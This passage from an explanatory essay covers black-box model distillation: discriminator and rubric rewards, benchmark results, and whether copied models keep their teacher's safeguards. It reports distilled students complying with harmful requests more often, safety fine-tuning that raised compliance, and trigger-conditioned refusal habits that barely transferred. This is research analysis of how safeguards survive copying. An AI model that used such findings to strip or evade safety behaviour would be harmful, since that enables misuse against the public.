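Those grades require the teacher's probabilities, which an outside developer usually can't get. But the developer can score a student's own answers using only text from the teacher.

One way is to train a discriminator, a model that tries to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. The student then earns a reward for responses that the discriminator takes for the teacher's. In principle this can recover a good deal. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of responses from each model to a prompt. The best possible discriminator gives response $y$ a probability $D(y)$ of coming from the teacher, where

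$$D(y)=\frac{p_T(y)}{p_T(y)+p_S(y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}=\log p_T(y)-\log p_S(y)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the grades that on-policy distillation would give the response's tokens. If the teacher writes a response three times as often as the student, the discriminator should assign odds of three to one that it came from the teacher, and the student's reward is $\ln 3 = 1.10$.

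A real discriminator has to learn from limited text and then estimate these odds for responses it has never seen. It can learn to rely on a shallow difference, such as length or formatting. It also has to keep learning as the student changes, and it gives one number for a whole response without showing how each token affected it.

Rubrics offer another way. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, use the following procedure for each prompt:

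1. The teacher writes four responses and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher model compares the two sets and writes between 4 and 12 criteria that a good response should meet, each with a weight.
3. The teacher model then checks each student response against each criterion, without seeing the teacher's responses.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets, and reinforcement learning makes the better responses more likely.

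In one example, a number theory problem has no solution because an odd number cannot be a multiple of 2024. The grading criteria carry weights of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3. A response that omits the parity argument but meets every other criterion scores 17 out of 22, or 0.77. A response with a made-up derivation and a guessed answer meets only the criterion for stating an answer, so it scores 5 out of 22, or 0.23. A judge that gave each response a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55, a much smaller difference.

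The first experiment used GPT-5.2 as a text-only teacher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. Training with rubrics raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2 to 65.0 per cent. Two methods that gave each response one overall score reached 61.6 and 62.5 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on separate criteria. A discriminator method called GAD reached only 27.5 per cent.

They also compared rubrics with ordinary on-policy distillation, using an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and averaging scores over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

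| Training | Average score | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.6% | |
| Text-only distillation | 17.3% | 4% |
| On-policy, with the teacher's probabilities | 32.8% | 42% |
| On-policy, with rubrics | 45.9% | 74% |
| Teacher | 56.5% | |

The text-only result is surprisingly low. Xie and colleagues reran similar comparisons, and their results suggest that more careful tuning could raise it. The rubric method's lead over the method that uses the teacher's probabilities is easier to explain, because the rubrics reward something different.

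On a fixed set of AIME responses, a correct response had a 90 per cent chance of getting a higher rubric score than an incorrect one. The teacher's probabilities ranked the correct response higher only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. As rubric training continued, the student's accuracy rose but the teacher's probability for the student's text fell, so the student was becoming less like its teacher.

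A developer who wants to copy a character loses information when the teacher model gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Twelve verdicts contain at most 12 bits of information about a whole response, and criteria for mathematics don't cover warmth or humour. A developer could add criteria for tone or values, but only if someone could put those qualities into words. A hidden preference could still be passed on if the teacher model's verdicts favoured it.

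Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's prompts suggests that developers already use closed models as graders. Some of the prompts had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained on such rewards would learn which answers Claude rates highly without training on Claude's own prose.

### Copied manner and copied skill

An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that imitation copied manner much more easily than ability. The researchers fine-tuned student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover heavily. They had picked up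 ChatGPT's fluent style but not its factual accuracy, and the crowd workers often missed the difference.

Later students learned far more than style. After training on teachers' answers, the Qwen3 and Thinking Machines students scored above 50 per cent on AIME 2024, which they could not have done by copying a confident tone. Both started from much stronger base models than those available in 2023. Teachers' answers to such problems also include worked steps, so a student can learn the method as well as the result.

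These results fit the narrower finding of 2023, since the later developers concentrated their data on the skills they wanted. But in *Imprinting*, all the students of Qwen3-32B also improved on questions from eight subjects outside science and mathematics, none of which had appeared in their training. How much a student gained depended on its starting point. On held-out science questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved by about 20 points after training on rewritten answers, while Granite typically improved by about 3.

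A teacher's name is probably the easiest part of its character to copy and to remove. If the training text includes answers such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", the student learns the name directly, but a developer can find and delete those answers with a simple search. A wrong name is weak evidence that a model's developer copied another company's assistant, because public web pages contain many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, and ordinary training on the web can teach a model to use either name. Telling the two causes apart would require a control student, as for any other trait. Values are harder to remove, since *Imprinting* found them in answers unrelated to values.

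### Do copied models keep their teacher's safeguards?

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as developing biological weapons or attacking computer systems. The post included no safety tests of a copied model. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says more cautiously that copying a model's abilities without its safety measures may increase the risk of misuse. In October, Anthropic wrote that developers had in practice released distilled models without proportionally strong safeguards. This concerns what developers chose to release, and it could be true even if safeguards were easy to copy.

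Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells the model that others are copying and supports export controls on advanced chips. The February post argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends partly on distillation and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed.

Some safeguards can't pass through distillation because they aren't in the teacher's text. Companies run separate software that screens requests and answers or watches for suspicious accounts, and a developer who copies the model has to build that software separately.

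The model's own refusals could transfer through text, but text about other subjects seems to transfer them poorly. The unmodified Qwen3-32B complied with 4.5 per cent of HarmBench's harmful requests. After training on Qwen3-32B's science answers, the Qwen2.5-7B student complied with 21.0 per cent and the Granite student with 9.0 per cent. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, ordinary text also barely transferred a habit of refusing requests that contained a trigger. The campaigns Anthropic describes mainly sought coding, reasoning and tool use. Answers to such prompts would contain few refusals, and a developer could discard any that appeared.

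A student model can learn to refuse requests if its training text contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that training student models on more of ChatGPT's answers made their text less toxic, because the models also learned to decline as ChatGPT did.

For broader values, the evidence goes against Anthropic's stronger suggestion that many protections disappear entirely. The harm-avoiding teacher made students more cautious even though the training text contained no refusals. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, text from an aligned teacher returned misaligned students to about the original model's level of alignment, though those students shared the teacher's starting weights. Inherited caution is still a weak safeguard, since even the most cautious Qwen student in the *Imprinting* table accepted the harm in 41 per cent of scenarios.

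How a developer trains the student after distillation can matter more than the choice of teacher. *Imprinting* tested two kinds of further safety training on students of the harm-accepting teacher: ordinary fine-tuning on safety data, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Further training | Qwen avoids harm | Granite avoids harm | Qwen complies with harmful requests | Granite complies with harmful requests |
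|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 28.1% | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 3.5% | 4.1% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Preference training | 39.3% | 65.5% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning on safety data made both students far less safe, while preference training cut their compliance with harmful requests to almost nothing. Anthropic's prediction is therefore reasonable for a developer who copies coding skills and does little else. But a developer can still add safeguards after distillation, so if a released model lacks them, the developer's priorities may be more to blame than any limit on what text can carry.

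Preference training reduced the teacher's influence but did not eliminate it. Before this training, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified teacher, by 14.6 points for Qwen and 16.6 points for Granite. After both groups had the same preference training, the gap was 12.8 points for Qwen and 7.0 points for Granite.
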